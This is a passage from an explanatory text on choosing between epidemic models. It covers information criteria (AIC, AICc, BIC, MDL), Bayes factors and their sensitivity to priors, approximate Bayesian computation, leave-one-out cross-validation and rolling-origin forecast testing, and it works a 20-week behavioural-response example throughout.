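*Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (Kitagawa, 2025) sets out this decomposition with a third term for how easy the particular dataset is to predict. That term averages zero, but its variance grows with the amount of data. It largely cancels when two similar models are fitted to the same data, so only differences in AIC are meaningful. The two models must also use the same observations on the same scale, so a forecaster cannot compare the AIC of a model for deaths with that of a model for the logarithm of deaths.

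Some methods correct for only half of the optimism. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) adjusts the log-likelihood by 0.5 per parameter because it estimates how well each model would do at its best possible parameter values. A forecaster has to use the estimated values, so needs the full correction. A prior that keeps ζ near plausible values reduces the overfitting, as *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) points out, so Bayesian criteria such as WAIC estimate an effective number of parameters instead of counting them.

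With one extra parameter, AIC selects the richer model whenever λ is above 2. This matches the regression result of Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in which including a variable improves forecasts once its squared noncentrality ψ² exceeds about 1. On average λ equals 1 + ψ², so λ − 1 estimates ψ², and λ > 2 means that the estimate is above 1. In the 20-week example the estimate is 6. The estimate is noisy, however, and even for a useless parameter λ exceeds 2 about 16% of the time, regardless of how much data the forecaster has.

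The argument also requires the new data to be a rerun of the same weeks under the same conditions. Forecasts cover later weeks, where errors in the parameters often matter more. In the town with steady deaths, the needless trend's estimation variance would average 0.4 times the noise variance in a rerun of the same five days, but it would be 1.1 times the noise variance on day 6. AIC therefore tends to underestimate how much forecast error is added by a parameter that bends the curve at the end of the record.

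### A larger correction for small samples

Akaike's penalty is a large-sample result. With few observations the fitted parameters absorb a noticeable part of the noise, the model underestimates how widely new data will scatter, and the optimism exceeds 1 per parameter. The corrected version is

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of observations. Kitagawa checked the simplest case by simulation. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, fitted to 25 observations, the true optimism was 2.27. AIC assumes 2, and the corrected formula gives 2.27. The formula suits linear regression with normal scatter and is only an approximation for an epidemic model. A common rule of thumb, which *The Application of Dynamic Models to the Exploration of β1-AR Overactivation* follows, is to use AICc when there are fewer than 40 observations per parameter. The behavioural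 model has five.

The small-sample correction in AICc can change which model AIC favours. *Mathematical Models of Early Hepatitis B Virus Dynamics in Humanized Mice* compares two models of the immune response, with four and five parameters, using eight data points per mouse. Uncorrected AIC favoured the five-parameter model for nine of 12 mice and gave the two models similar scores for the other three. The study counts the error variance as a parameter. On that count, AIC favours the larger model if it reduces the squared error by at least about 22%, whereas AICc would require a squared error about 1,100 times smaller. Eight data points are too few to choose between these models by penalising extra parameters.

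The AICc formula fails when a model has nearly as many parameters as observations. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a rescaled AICc to compare 14 models of early outbreaks in China, in 27 groups of competing fits. In 18 of the 27 groups, the model with the lowest AICc also had the lowest error on later data. This is far better than chance, since each group had four or five models.

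But after only 10 days of data from Shanghai, a model in which people become aware of the epidemic and protect themselves had the best score by a wide margin, −17.8. Its later forecasts had a root-mean-square error of about 7,200 cases, against 25 for a simple S-shaped curve that scored 3.9. The awareness model had more parameters than there were days, so the denominator of the correction was negative and the penalty improved the model's score instead of worsening it. With 30 days of data, the same model had both the best score and the lowest error of the five compartmental models, so its poor early forecasts were not evidence against the mechanism.

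### BIC and the search for the true model

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with the logarithm of the sample size:

BIC = −2ℓ + k·ln(n)

AIC estimates which fitted model would better predict similar data, even if both are wrong. BIC is instead designed to maximise the probability of choosing the true model in large samples, according to *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* (2016).

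The logarithm comes from averaging the likelihood over all possible values of ζ instead of taking the best one. With n observations, the data confine ζ to a range with width proportional to 1/√n. If the forecaster initially spread belief over a fixed range, only a share of that belief proportional to 1/√n lies where the fit is good. The averaged likelihood therefore falls by a factor of about √n, its logarithm falls by ln(n)/2, and doubling that gives ln(n). The result roughly approximates a Bayes factor that assumes a particular vague prior.

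BIC's penalty is larger than AIC's with eight or more observations. A forecaster who uses BIC accepts a useless parameter about 8% of the time with 20 observations and about 0.9% of the time with 1,000. With AIC, the rate stays at 16%. However, BIC more often rejects effects that are real but weak, including some that would have improved the forecasts.

The scores for the 20 weeks of deaths are:

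| Criterion | Baseline (k = 3) | Richer model (k = 4) | Richer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 230.0 | 225.0 | 5.0 |
| AICc | 231.5 | 227.7 | 3.8 |
| BIC | 233.0 | 229.0 | 4.0 |

Each lead equals λ (7.0) minus the penalty for one extra parameter, which is 2.0 for AIC, 3.2 for AICc and 3.0 for BIC. In a sample this small, AICc penalizes the extra parameter slightly more than BIC does.

A lead Δ converts into a weight. For two models, the BIC weight of the leader is

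1/(1 + exp(−Δ/2))

which is about 0.88 here. It approximates the probability that the richer model is the true one, provided that one of the two is true and that the forecaster considered them equally probable beforehand. Odds of about seven to one are good evidence but much less striking than a p-value of 0.008, or than the original factor of 33.

### A parameter that cannot be negative

A negative ζ would mean that people seek more contact as deaths rise, so the forecaster restricts ζ to zero or above. If ζ is really zero, noise would make the unrestricted estimate negative in about half of all datasets. In those datasets, the restricted estimate is exactly zero, so the two models coincide and λ = 0. In the other half, λ follows the usual chi-squared distribution. The p-value for λ = 7.0 is therefore half of 0.008, or 0.004.

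The boundary also affects AIC. A useless ζ raises the log-likelihood of the fitted data by only 0.25 on average and lowers that of new data by 0.25, so a penalty of 1 would be enough when the true value is zero. The usual penalty of 2 is too strict in that case, which makes the lead of 5.0 slightly more convincing.

Halving the p-value is correct only when a single parameter is at its boundary. If the forecaster adds two responses that can't be negative, one to deaths and one to hospital admissions, and their estimates are uncorrelated, λ follows a mixture of zero, chi-squared with one degree of freedom and chi-squared with two. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) gives the proportions as 25%, 50% and 25%, so a λ of 7.0 has a p-value of 0.012. The proportions change if the estimates are correlated, as these probably would be, and Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues give the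 formula. According to *The asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic* (2025), halving the p-value is also wrong if the second parameter at its boundary is one the forecaster isn't testing.

Estimating a delay causes a different problem. People may respond to the deaths of two or three weeks ago, so the forecaster might estimate the delay along with ζ. When ζ is zero, the delay has no effect on the curve, so the fit can use whichever delay best matches the noise. Ekvall, Hössjer and colleagues (2026) show in *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* that in such problems λ behaves like the largest of a family of mixtures, one for each possible value of the parameter that has no effect. λ therefore tends to be larger than the 50:50 rule predicts, and the halved p-value exaggerates the evidence.

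The forecaster can calculate the p-value by simulation instead of using a formula. This involves simulating perhaps 1,000 records of 20 weeks each from the fitted baseline, in which nobody responds to deaths, and fitting both models to each record. The p-value is the share of records in which λ is at least 7.0. Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues note that such simulations are often too slow for routine use, but a four-parameter epidemic model usually takes little time to fit.

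### Smoothed and autocorrelated data

All these formulas assume that each observation adds independent information about the curve. Health agencies often publish deaths as seven-day averages, and a forecaster might fit 140 daily averages instead of 20 weekly totals. Neighbouring averages share six of their seven days. For an effect that changes slowly, such as a behavioural response, the 140 averages contain about as much information as 20 independent weeks. If the forecaster treats them as independent in the likelihood, λ will be roughly seven times too large. AIC would then favour a useless parameter about 59% of the time instead of 16%. BIC would do so about 40% of the time, because its penalty rises only from 3.0 to 4.9.

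Cumulative counts are worse, since each one contains all the earlier ones. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2015), King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels, then fitted an epidemic model to the weekly and to the cumulative cases. With cumulative cases, the 99% confidence intervals for R0 contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The estimates were about right on average, so they did not reveal the problem.

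The same false precision appears in published work on the West African Ebola epidemic. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, found that intervals for R0 were typically about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts than in models fitted to separate counts for each week or similar period. That comparison covers only 16 estimates from eight publications, and the models also differed in other ways.

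A model's errors on raw weekly totals can also be autocorrelated, for example when the model runs below the data for a month and then above them for a month. To check, the forecaster subtracts the fitted curve from the data and calculates the correlation between each week's residual and the next. The residuals should come from the complex model, because the baseline's may be correlated only because it lacks the mechanism being tested. With 20 weeks of data, a correlation above about 0.45 is unlikely to be due to chance.

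If the correlation is r and fades steadily with time, λ is too large by a factor of roughly (1 + r)/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the λ of 7.0 shrinks to 2.3 and the lead on AIC falls from 5.0 to 0.3. A correlation that few readers would notice on a graph could remove half the apparent lead in a published comparison.

The best remedy is to fit raw counts rather than cumulative ones, as King and colleagues recommend in all cases. If residuals are still correlated, the forecaster can include the correlations in the likelihood. *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* (2026) writes AIC this way, using a covariance matrix that describes how the errors in each pair of observations vary together. The penalty is still 2 per parameter. Another option is a stochastic epidemic model, in which chance affects transmission, so a random rise in infections one week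 affects the next.

### The wrong error model

Using the same error model for both models makes the comparison fair, but that error model can still be wrong. If the forecaster assumes Poisson scatter and the real counts vary more widely, any parameter that fits some of the random variation raises the likelihood too much and appears worth including.

Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, simulated outbreaks in which the variance of the counts was a fixed multiple of their mean. The 90% intervals from a Poisson model contained the true reproduction number 82% of the time when the multiple was 1.5, but only 50% of the time when it was 6. In a model comparison, a variance six times the mean makes the likelihood-ratio statistic λ about six times too large, so AIC would favour a useless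 parameter 56% of the time.

Such variation is common. Němcová and colleagues found that a negative binomial model had a lower AIC than the Poisson model in every time window for COVID-19 in Austria and influenza among US military personnel. For Ebola in Guinea, where counts were lower, it had the lower AIC in more than three quarters of the windows. Dividing each squared residual by the variance that the error model implies checks for this problem. The ratios should average about 1, and an average of 3 means that λ is about three times too large. Refitting both models with negative binomial scatter corrects this.

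Rare, very large errors also distort the penalty. Kitagawa fitted a normal distribution to data from a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values. The correct penalty for the two parameters was about 3.5 on the log-likelihood scale, while AIC subtracts 2. With 25 observations, the correct penalty was 3.9, but a more general criterion that estimates the penalty from the data gave an average of 2.6. With so few data, a forecaster does better to choose an error distribution that allows for extreme values than to correct the penalty afterwards.

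### Flexibility that a parameter count misses

AIC and BIC treat all parameters alike, although some make a model far more flexible than others. Myung, Pitt and colleagues, in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, demonstrated this with two psychological models of how people combine two clues, such as the sight and the sound of a spoken syllable. Each clue gets a strength between 0 and 1. One model averages the two strengths, a and b. The other combines them as

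ab/(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

so that two fairly strong clues produce near certainty. The models have the same number of parameters, so AIC and BIC always choose whichever fits better.

Myung and colleagues generated data from each model and checked which one the criteria selected. When the data came from the multiplying model, the criteria always selected it. When the data came from the averaging model, the criteria wrongly selected the multiplying model 51% of the time with a sample size of 20, and 17% of the time with 150. These errors occurred because the multiplying model was more flexible and could fit the averaging model's data, including the noise.

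Their alternative, minimum description length (MDL), adds a term for functional form:

MDL = −ℓ + (k/2)·ln(n/2π) + ln(V)

V measures how many distinguishable patterns a model can produce as its parameters vary over their whole range. By this measure, the multiplying model could produce about 6,200 patterns for every one that the averaging model could. MDL chose correctly for every dataset from the averaging model, but with the smaller sample it wrongly chose the averaging model for 11% of datasets from the multiplying model. In a second pair of models, whose flexibility differed by a factor of less than two, MDL had little advantage over AIC and BIC.

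A forecaster could replace the behavioural response to deaths with a rule that transmission halves on some unknown date. Each rule adds one parameter, but the date can be fitted to whichever of the 20 weeks happens to precede a downturn. The response to deaths has much less freedom because it has to follow the deaths. If the date rule's AIC is lower by 1 or 2 points, its flexibility could easily be the reason.

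V is hard to calculate for most epidemic models, but a forecaster can instead repeat the experiment of Myung and colleagues. The forecaster generates artificial outbreaks from each fitted model, fits both models to every outbreak, and counts how often the criterion selects the one that generated the outbreak. If the criterion selects the date rule for half of the outbreaks in which people responded to deaths, then selecting it on the real data is very weak evidence for the date rule.

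### Trying many forms

A related problem arises when the forecaster tries several rules and reports the best. For example, the rules might have people respond to deaths, to cases, to the weekly change in either, or to the square root of deaths. Each version has k = 4, and the published AIC includes no penalty for trying the others. If ten useless versions were independent and the extra parameter in each could take either sign, there would be an 82% chance that at least one beat the baseline on AIC. There would be about an 8% chance that at least one reached a λ of 7.0, ten times the p-value for a single test. Real versions are not independent, and calculating the true figures requires knowing what the forecaster tried.

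Saumard and Navarro (2018), in *Finite sample improvement of Akaike's Information Criterion*, address a version of this problem in choosing the number of bars in a histogram. Among many candidates, some score well by luck, and ordinary AIC tends to overfit when there is little data. Saumard and Navarro increase the penalty to allow for these chance deviations, and the modified criterion outperforms AICc in their experiments. Their method is specific to histograms, so it doesn't supply a ready-made penalty for epidemic models.

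The forecaster can instead list every form in the protocol and publish all the scores. The simulated test can also repeat the search made in the real analysis. For each artificial record from the baseline, the forecaster fits all ten forms and keeps the best λ. The forecaster then compares the real λ of 7.0 with those best values. This works only if the forecaster includes the forms they tried and abandoned.

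### What a winning score permits

If the residuals are independent, the error model is suitable and there was no hidden search, the forecaster can write that, of the two models tried on these 20 weeks, the one with behavioural feedback is expected to predict similar data better, and that its BIC weight is 0.88. This result doesn't show whether either model fits well, though readers often take more from it than they should. If both log-likelihoods were 100 lower, both models would describe the deaths very badly, but every lead and weight would be the same.

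A model can have the lower AIC even when it omits something known to be real. *Mathematical modelling and time series clustering of Mpox outbreak* compared an SEIR model with an SIR model, which has no exposed group for people in the latent period. SIR had an AIC of 1107.68 and a weight of 0.815, and SEIR had 1110.65 and 0.185. The weight of 0.815 is not the probability that mpox has no latent period. The study adopted SIR for its simplicity and good fit, while acknowledging that SEIR accounts for the latent period.

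Those two scores can also help check the fits. When one model is a special case of another, the larger model's best-fit AIC can be higher by at most 2 for each extra parameter. SIR is the limiting case of SEIR as the exposed period shrinks to zero, so if the length of that period was SEIR's only extra parameter, its AIC should be at most 2 higher than SIR's. The gap was 2.97, so either the exposed period was held at a fixed value or the search stopped before finding SEIR's best fit.

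Checking whether a model is adequate requires a separate measurement. *Model selection and parameter estimation for dynamic epidemic models via iterated filtering*, a study of rotavirus in Germany, used AIC to rank its models and then counted how many observations fell inside each model's 95% prediction intervals. In the 20-week example, about 19 of the weekly counts should fall inside. If only 12 do, both models describe the data poorly, even though the behavioural model is the better of the two.

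King and colleagues applied a stricter check to a stochastic SEIR model of the Ebola epidemic. They fitted the model to weekly cases, ran 500 simulations for each country, and compared the correlation between successive weeks in the simulations with that in the data. The real series for Guinea and Liberia were smoother than almost all the simulated ones, so the model was missing something about how the disease spread there. The model passed this check for Sierra Leone but looked less plausible under stricter ones.

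## Bayesian comparisons and their dependence on priors

AIC and BIC score each model at its best-fitting parameter values. A Bayesian comparison instead averages the model's fit over all the values the forecaster considered plausible before seeing the data. The forecaster doesn't need to count parameters, but the result depends on which values seemed plausible.

### Averaging the likelihood over the prior

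The marginal likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over its prior:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ)·p(θ) dθ

Here y is the data, θ stands for all the model's parameters, and p(θ) is the prior density. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. If the forecaster considered the models equally probable before seeing the data, a Bayes factor of 4 for the complex model makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour.

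In the 20-week example, the deaths were about 33 times more probable under the best behavioural fit than under the best baseline fit. Suppose that fit has ζ = 0.02, with a standard error of 0.0076, and that the log-likelihood is a parabola around it. The deaths are then about 14 times more probable than under the baseline if ζ is 0.01 or 0.03, equally probable if ζ is 0.04, and about 80 times less probable if ζ is 0.05. With a uniform prior from 0 to 0.05, the average of this ratio is 12.5, which is the Bayes factor for the behavioural model. (This assumes that the data determine the other parameters well and that their priors are flat.)

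The drop from 33 to 12.5 is the penalty for flexibility, which arises because the prior gave weight to strong responses that fit these deaths worse than no response does. More generally, a model's probabilities for all possible datasets must add up to 1, so a model that can produce many kinds of epidemic has less probability left for each.

The size of the penalty depends on how much of the prior range the data rule out. If earlier surveys had put ζ at 0.02, give or take 0.002, the Bayes factor would be about 32, with almost no penalty for the extra parameter. A parameter that has no effect on the predictions also adds no penalty to the Bayes factor, but it still raises AIC by 2.

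The marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior, can be difficult to compute. Nelson, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the Bayesian Evidence for a Planet in Radial Velocity Data*, gave several teams of astronomers the same six simulated datasets, likelihood and priors. The teams' estimates of the marginal likelihood differed by a factor of about 3 for models with no planets, about 10 for models with one, and more than 10,000 for models with three. Most methods gave error estimates much smaller than this spread. Error estimates based on comparing several independent runs were plausible, so it is worth repeating the calculation even for a small epidemic model.

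### A shortcut for nested models

When the baseline is the richer model with ζ = 0, the forecaster can avoid both integrals. The Savage–Dickey density ratio gives the Bayes factor for the baseline as

p(ζ = 0 | y) / p(ζ = 0)

The numerator is the posterior density at zero, which measures how plausible ζ = 0 is within the richer model given the data. The denominator is the prior density at zero, which is 20 for a uniform prior from 0 to 0.05. In the example the posterior density at zero is 1.6, so the ratio is 0.08. Its inverse is 12.5, the same Bayes factor for the behavioural model as before.

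The formula has a condition. As *A general approximation to nested Bayes factors with informed priors* (2022) explains, the richer model must reduce to the baseline at ζ = 0, including its priors for the shared parameters. This can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence*, use a rule in which people reduce their contacts by the fraction

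r = 1/(1 + exp(−k·(p − c)))

where p is the share of the population that is infectious, c is the share at which people halve their contacts, and k is how sharply they respond. With k = 0, the reduction is one half at every prevalence. The result is an ordinary SIR model with half the transmission rate, so a prior of 0.4 to 3.0 per week for transmission effectively becomes 0.2 to 1.5. A Savage–Dickey ratio at k = 0 would compare the behavioural model with a baseline that has the wrong prior. Barboza and colleagues did not calculate Bayes factors, so this doesn't affect their results.

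Forecasters usually estimate the posterior density from random draws, often with a smoothing method such as kernel density estimation, as in *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026). Two problems arise when ζ can't be negative. Ordinary smoothing spreads some probability below zero, which roughly halves the estimated density at zero and doubles the apparent evidence for behaviour. There may also be very few draws near zero; in the example, only about eight of 4,000 would lie below 0.001. A smoothing method designed for boundaries fixes the first problem, and more draws reduce the second.

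### How the prior's width changes the answer

For a uniform prior from 0 to W that easily covers the plausible values, the Bayes factor for the behavioural model is approximately

exp(λ/2)·√(2π)·s/W

where λ is the likelihood-ratio statistic (7.0 in the example) and s is the standard error of ζ. *Applications of Bayesian model selection to cosmological parameters* likewise expresses the Bayes factor through two quantities, the distance of the estimate from the baseline's value in standard errors and the ratio of the standard error to the prior's width.

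The data in the example rule out ζ above 0.05. If the forecaster widens the prior from 0–0.05 to 0–0.10, the fit and the estimate of ζ stay the same, but half the prior now lies where the likelihood is practically zero. The Bayes factor therefore halves, from 12.5 to 6.2, without any new information about the epidemic.

| Prior for ζ | Bayes factor for the behavioural model | Its probability, starting from even odds |
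|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.02 | 15.0 | 0.94 |
| Uniform, 0 to 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.93 |
| Uniform on a log scale, 0.0001 to 0.05 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| Uniform, 0 to 0.10 | 6.2 | 0.86 |
| Uniform, 0 to 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

The half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. BIC gave the behavioural model a weight of 0.88. Using BIC here is like using a uniform prior from 0 to about 0.085.

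A vague prior on the complex model's extra parameters therefore favours the baseline in a Bayes factor. Modellers often widen a prior to avoid influencing a parameter's estimate, and with enough data this is harmless for estimation. But for any finite dataset, a sufficiently wide prior makes the Bayes factor favour the baseline.

The best safeguard is to report the Bayes factor for several defensible priors, chosen before fitting. A forecaster can judge whether a prior is defensible by working out how it implies people would behave. If ζ were 1, ten deaths a day would reduce transmission by more than 99.99%, so the prior in the last row of the table is not defensible. Pant and colleagues justified their uniform prior of 0 to 0.05 in this way, noting that a ζ of 0.05 reduces transmission moderately at 10 deaths a day and almost completely at 100.

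However, ζ measures the response to each daily death, regardless of population. In a large state with 500 deaths a day, any ζ above 0.01 would reduce transmission by more than 99%. Four fifths of the same prior would then fall on values that almost stop transmission, and the Bayes factor would penalise the behavioural model for this. Pant and colleagues used one prior for all 20 of their locations. Defining ζ per death per million people would give that prior roughly the same meaning in each location.

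Priors on shared parameters can matter too. *Applications of Bayesian model selection to cosmological parameters* treats them as unimportant because they cancel in the ratio. This is a good approximation when the data determine the shared parameters well, whatever the value of ζ. But a behavioural model generally needs a higher R0 than the baseline to match the same early growth. A prior that stopped at an R0 of 3 could exclude the behavioural model's best fits but not the baseline's.

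### Accepting simulations that resemble the data

When a model is easy to simulate but its likelihood is impractical to calculate, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the likelihood with a comparison between simulated and real data. To compare two models, the forecaster picks one at random, draws its parameters from the prior, simulates an epidemic, and keeps the run if its distance from the data is below a chosen tolerance. After many repetitions, the ratio of the two models' acceptance rates gives the Bayes factor. If 400 of 100,000 behavioural runs are kept but only 50 of 100,000 baseline runs are, the Bayes factor is 8.

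Depending on the tolerance, the Bayes factor can take almost any value. If the tolerance is loose enough to accept every run, the Bayes factor is 1 whatever the data. Suppose instead that the models are deterministic, so that each set of parameters gives a single curve, and that the closest baseline run is at a distance of 0.04 from the data and the closest behavioural run at 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.03, no baseline run is accepted, and the Bayes factor in favour of the behavioural model is infinite. Random variation in deaths could easily account for the gap between 0.01 and 0.04, but the simulations leave it out, so the tolerance in effect serves as the error model.

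Pant and colleagues used deterministic models and a sequential form of ABC, which tightens the tolerance in stages. They took each Bayes factor from the first stage at which the models' probabilities had settled and the baseline still had accepted runs. This avoids infinite Bayes factors, but their size still depends on which stage the rule selects.

The tolerance must also be the same for both models. Barboza and colleagues ran 500,000 simulations of each of four models for New York City and kept the closest 0.5% for each. This is reasonable for estimating parameters, but it gives every model the same acceptance rate, so the ratio of those rates would always be 1. They compared errors on the fitted data instead. A model with 14 parameters had a weighted interval score (WIS) of 831, which was worse than the 781 for a model with three. The 14-parameter model's 50% intervals were also far too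 wide, since they contained all 24 scored weeks.

The comparison also depends on the distance measure. If a curve misses a peak of 200 deaths by 10% and a later count of 20 deaths by 50%, squared errors give the first miss four times as much weight as the second. Squared differences between logarithms give the second about 18 times as much weight as the first. Pant and colleagues used ordinary squared errors, and Barboza and colleagues used logarithms. Because behavioural feedback mainly changes the slow decline after the peak, a comparison based on logarithms would put more weight on the period in which the two models differ most.

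Many ABC studies compare summary statistics, such as total deaths and the date of the peak, rather than the whole dataset. *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) shows that a summary can be enough to estimate each model's parameters and still be useless for choosing between the models. One example compares the Poisson and geometric distributions for counts. The sum of the counts is all that is needed to estimate the parameter of either distribution, but it doesn't measure how widely the individual counts scatter, which distinguishes the two. With the paper's priors and a true mean of 2, the Bayes factor based on the sum approaches 0.61 as the data grow, whichever distribution produced them, and more computing power doesn't correct this.

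Robert and colleagues compared approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) with likelihood-based estimates on simulated genetic data. With 24 summary statistics, the two methods almost always chose the same model. With 15, they disagreed in 12% of datasets, and in a more complex problem, in 26%. With much more informative data, ABC always chose the correct model. Robert and colleagues therefore recommend treating ABC model choice as exploratory unless the forecaster has checked its error rate on data simulated from each model.

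The warning does not apply to ABC that uses the entire dataset. Both epidemic studies compared the models with the full series of counts, which avoids the loss of information but not the problems with tolerance and distance. Some whole-data methods, including those in *Approximate Bayesian Computation with Statistical Distances for Model Selection* (2024), compare the distribution of simulated values with that of the observed values. Applied directly to weekly deaths, such a comparison would ignore their order, which contains most of the evidence about behaviour.

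The likelihood of a deterministic epidemic model with Poisson or negative binomial scatter takes a fraction of a second to compute. A forecaster with such a model should use that likelihood and save approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) for models that need it.

### Estimating predictive accuracy

Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) has a different aim. It removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, and records the log of the probability that the model gives to the missing observation. After doing this for every observation, the forecaster adds up the results:

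elpd = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Here y₋ᵢ is the data without observation i, and elpd stands for expected log predictive density. Higher is better. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates nearly the same quantity from a single fit:

WAIC = −2·Σ [log(mean of p(yᵢ | θ)) − variance of log p(yᵢ | θ)]

The mean and variance are taken over the posterior, and the sum of the variances is an effective number of parameters. Lower WAIC is better because of the factor of −2. *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* (2022) uses WAIC to rank several forms of behavioural response, from a simple threshold to flexible curves, in two waves of COVID-19 in New York City.

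Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, write each LOO term as a ratio of marginal likelihoods:

p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) = p(y) / p(y₋ᵢ)

LOO depends much less on the prior. If the forecaster doubles the width of the prior for ζ, the marginal likelihoods with and without the held-out week both halve, so their ratio stays the same, provided the remaining weeks still rule out the added range.

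The marginal likelihood is also the product of successive forecasts, p(y₁)·p(y₂ | y₁)·p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) and so on. The first forecasts depend almost entirely on the prior. A Bayes factor therefore penalises a model for vague predictions in week 1, while leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) measures how well the model predicts after learning from nearly all the data. A forecaster who already has 20 weeks of death counts usually cares more about what LOO measures.

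Refitting a model once for each left-out observation can be slow, so software usually reweights the draws from one full fit. For observation i, each draw gets a weight proportional to 1/p(yᵢ | θ). If the observation strongly influences the fit, a few draws can get most of the weight. The Pareto-k diagnostic measures this risk, and Vehtari and Bockting found that the standard reweighting method is trustworthy only when every value is below 0.7. Full refitting can also fail, for example with an extreme outlier. With 20 weeks of data and a four-parameter model, refitting is fast, and the forecaster can repeat it to check that the total is stable.

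A serious limitation of LOO for epidemics is that when it removes week 10, the model is still fitted to weeks 9 and 11, so it only has to fill a gap. To test a forecast of week 10, the forecaster must fit the model only to earlier weeks. Correlated errors also make LOO less reliable for choosing between models. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, simulated time series and found that scoring each point separately picked the worse model more often as the correlation grew. Scoring several points jointly largely avoided this. They accept ordinary LOO as a first pass when correlation is not very strong, and would rely on it only if the result is clear.

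### Why the standard error of a LOO difference can mislead

To compare two models, the forecaster subtracts their LOO terms for each observation and adds up the differences dᵢ. The usual standard error of this total is

SE = √( n/(n − 1)·Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² )

where d̄ is the average difference. Many analysts treat a total of two or more standard errors as clear evidence that one model predicts better. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, tested this standard error on thousands of simulated datasets and found three situations in which it is unreliable.

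Comparison by leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) fails when the models make similar predictions, which is common when one is nested in the other. As in the earlier argument about a useless parameter, suppose the true value of ζ is zero, its estimate misses zero by z standard errors, and there is plenty of data. LOO estimates the richer model's gain at about z²/2 − 1, with a standard error of about |z|, but the true gain on new data is −z²/2. If z = 0.3, LOO estimates a loss of 0.96 with a standard error of 0.3, which looks conclusive, but the true loss is only 0.05. If z = 2, LOO estimates a gain of 1, but the true result is a loss of 2.

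The error in the LOO difference is about z² − 1, which has a standard deviation of 1.4 and a strongly lopsided distribution. The reported standard error is smaller than 1.4 in about 84% of datasets. Sivula and colleagues prove that in linear regression the distribution stays lopsided no matter how much data the forecaster collects. They also tried the Bayesian bootstrap, which randomly reweights the individual differences, but it did no better.

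The second situation is a small dataset, such as twenty weekly counts. Sivula and colleagues suggest caution below about 100 observations, because the standard error tends to be too small and LOO can't reliably detect small differences.

The third problem is misspecification, particularly outliers that neither model can explain. If a health agency adds a backlog of 300 deaths to one week's count, that week can bias the estimated difference between the models in either direction, and the standard error does not reflect this bias. The forecaster should correct the record or choose a suitable error model before using LOO.

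The standard error works better when the models clearly differ. In simulations with 128 observations and a moderate real effect, the normal approximation described the uncertainty well. Sivula and colleagues point out that when two models predict almost equally well, choosing the wrong one reduces accuracy only slightly, and the posterior for the extra parameter may be more informative than the LOO difference.

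### Choosing a method and handling disagreement

A Bayes factor can assess whether the data support a non-zero ζ, provided the forecaster can defend the priors. LOO estimates how well each model predicts observations like those already collected, and WAIC is a quicker approximation to it. If WAIC and LOO disagree noticeably, a few influential observations are probably the cause, and the forecaster should refit without them rather than rely on WAIC. When there are many candidate models, Sivula and colleagues advise against selecting one directly by cross-validation, because the best score may be due to luck.

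When a Bayes factor and LOO disagree, the forecaster should check the prior first. In the 20-week example, the Bayes factor slightly favours the baseline under a uniform prior from 0 to 1, while LOO still favours the behavioural model. That prior includes absurd responses, so the disagreement is no reason to doubt the mechanism.

The Bayes factor and LOO can also disagree when the prior is sensible. In a large dataset, suppose the estimate of ζ, which measures the response to deaths, is two standard errors from zero and the standard error is a hundredth of the prior's width. The Bayes factor favours the baseline by about 5 to 1, while LOO gives the behavioural model a gain of about 1, with a standard error of 2. The evidence for a response is weak, and including it would make little difference to predictions. A forecaster could reasonably keep ζ in the model but should not claim to have detected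 a response to deaths.

For the 20 weeks of deaths, the Bayes factor is between about 6 and 15 under the first four priors in the table. The LOO gain is about 2.5 by the large-sample approximation, with a standard error of 2.6. The forecaster can report fairly good evidence that ζ is above zero, though the odds vary by a factor of more than two depending on the prior. An improvement in predictions is probable but uncertain.

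## Testing forecasts on data held back in time

The most direct way to test whether the richer model forecasts better is to fit both models to the data recorded before a chosen date, forecast the later data with each, and compare the errors. Few studies of behavioural models include this test. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with behavioural feedback, in which 68% of the studies fitted a model to data but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened.

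### Moving the forecast origin forward

Statisticians call the procedure rolling-origin testing. For the 20 weekly death counts of the earlier example, it has five steps:

1. Choose the first forecast origin, for example week 8, and hide weeks 9 to 20.
2. Fit both models to weeks 1 to 8, estimating every parameter from scratch, including the scatter of the counts.
3. Forecast weeks 9 to 12 with each model, including prediction intervals.
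4. Score the forecasts against the observed deaths, and record the scores separately for each horizon.
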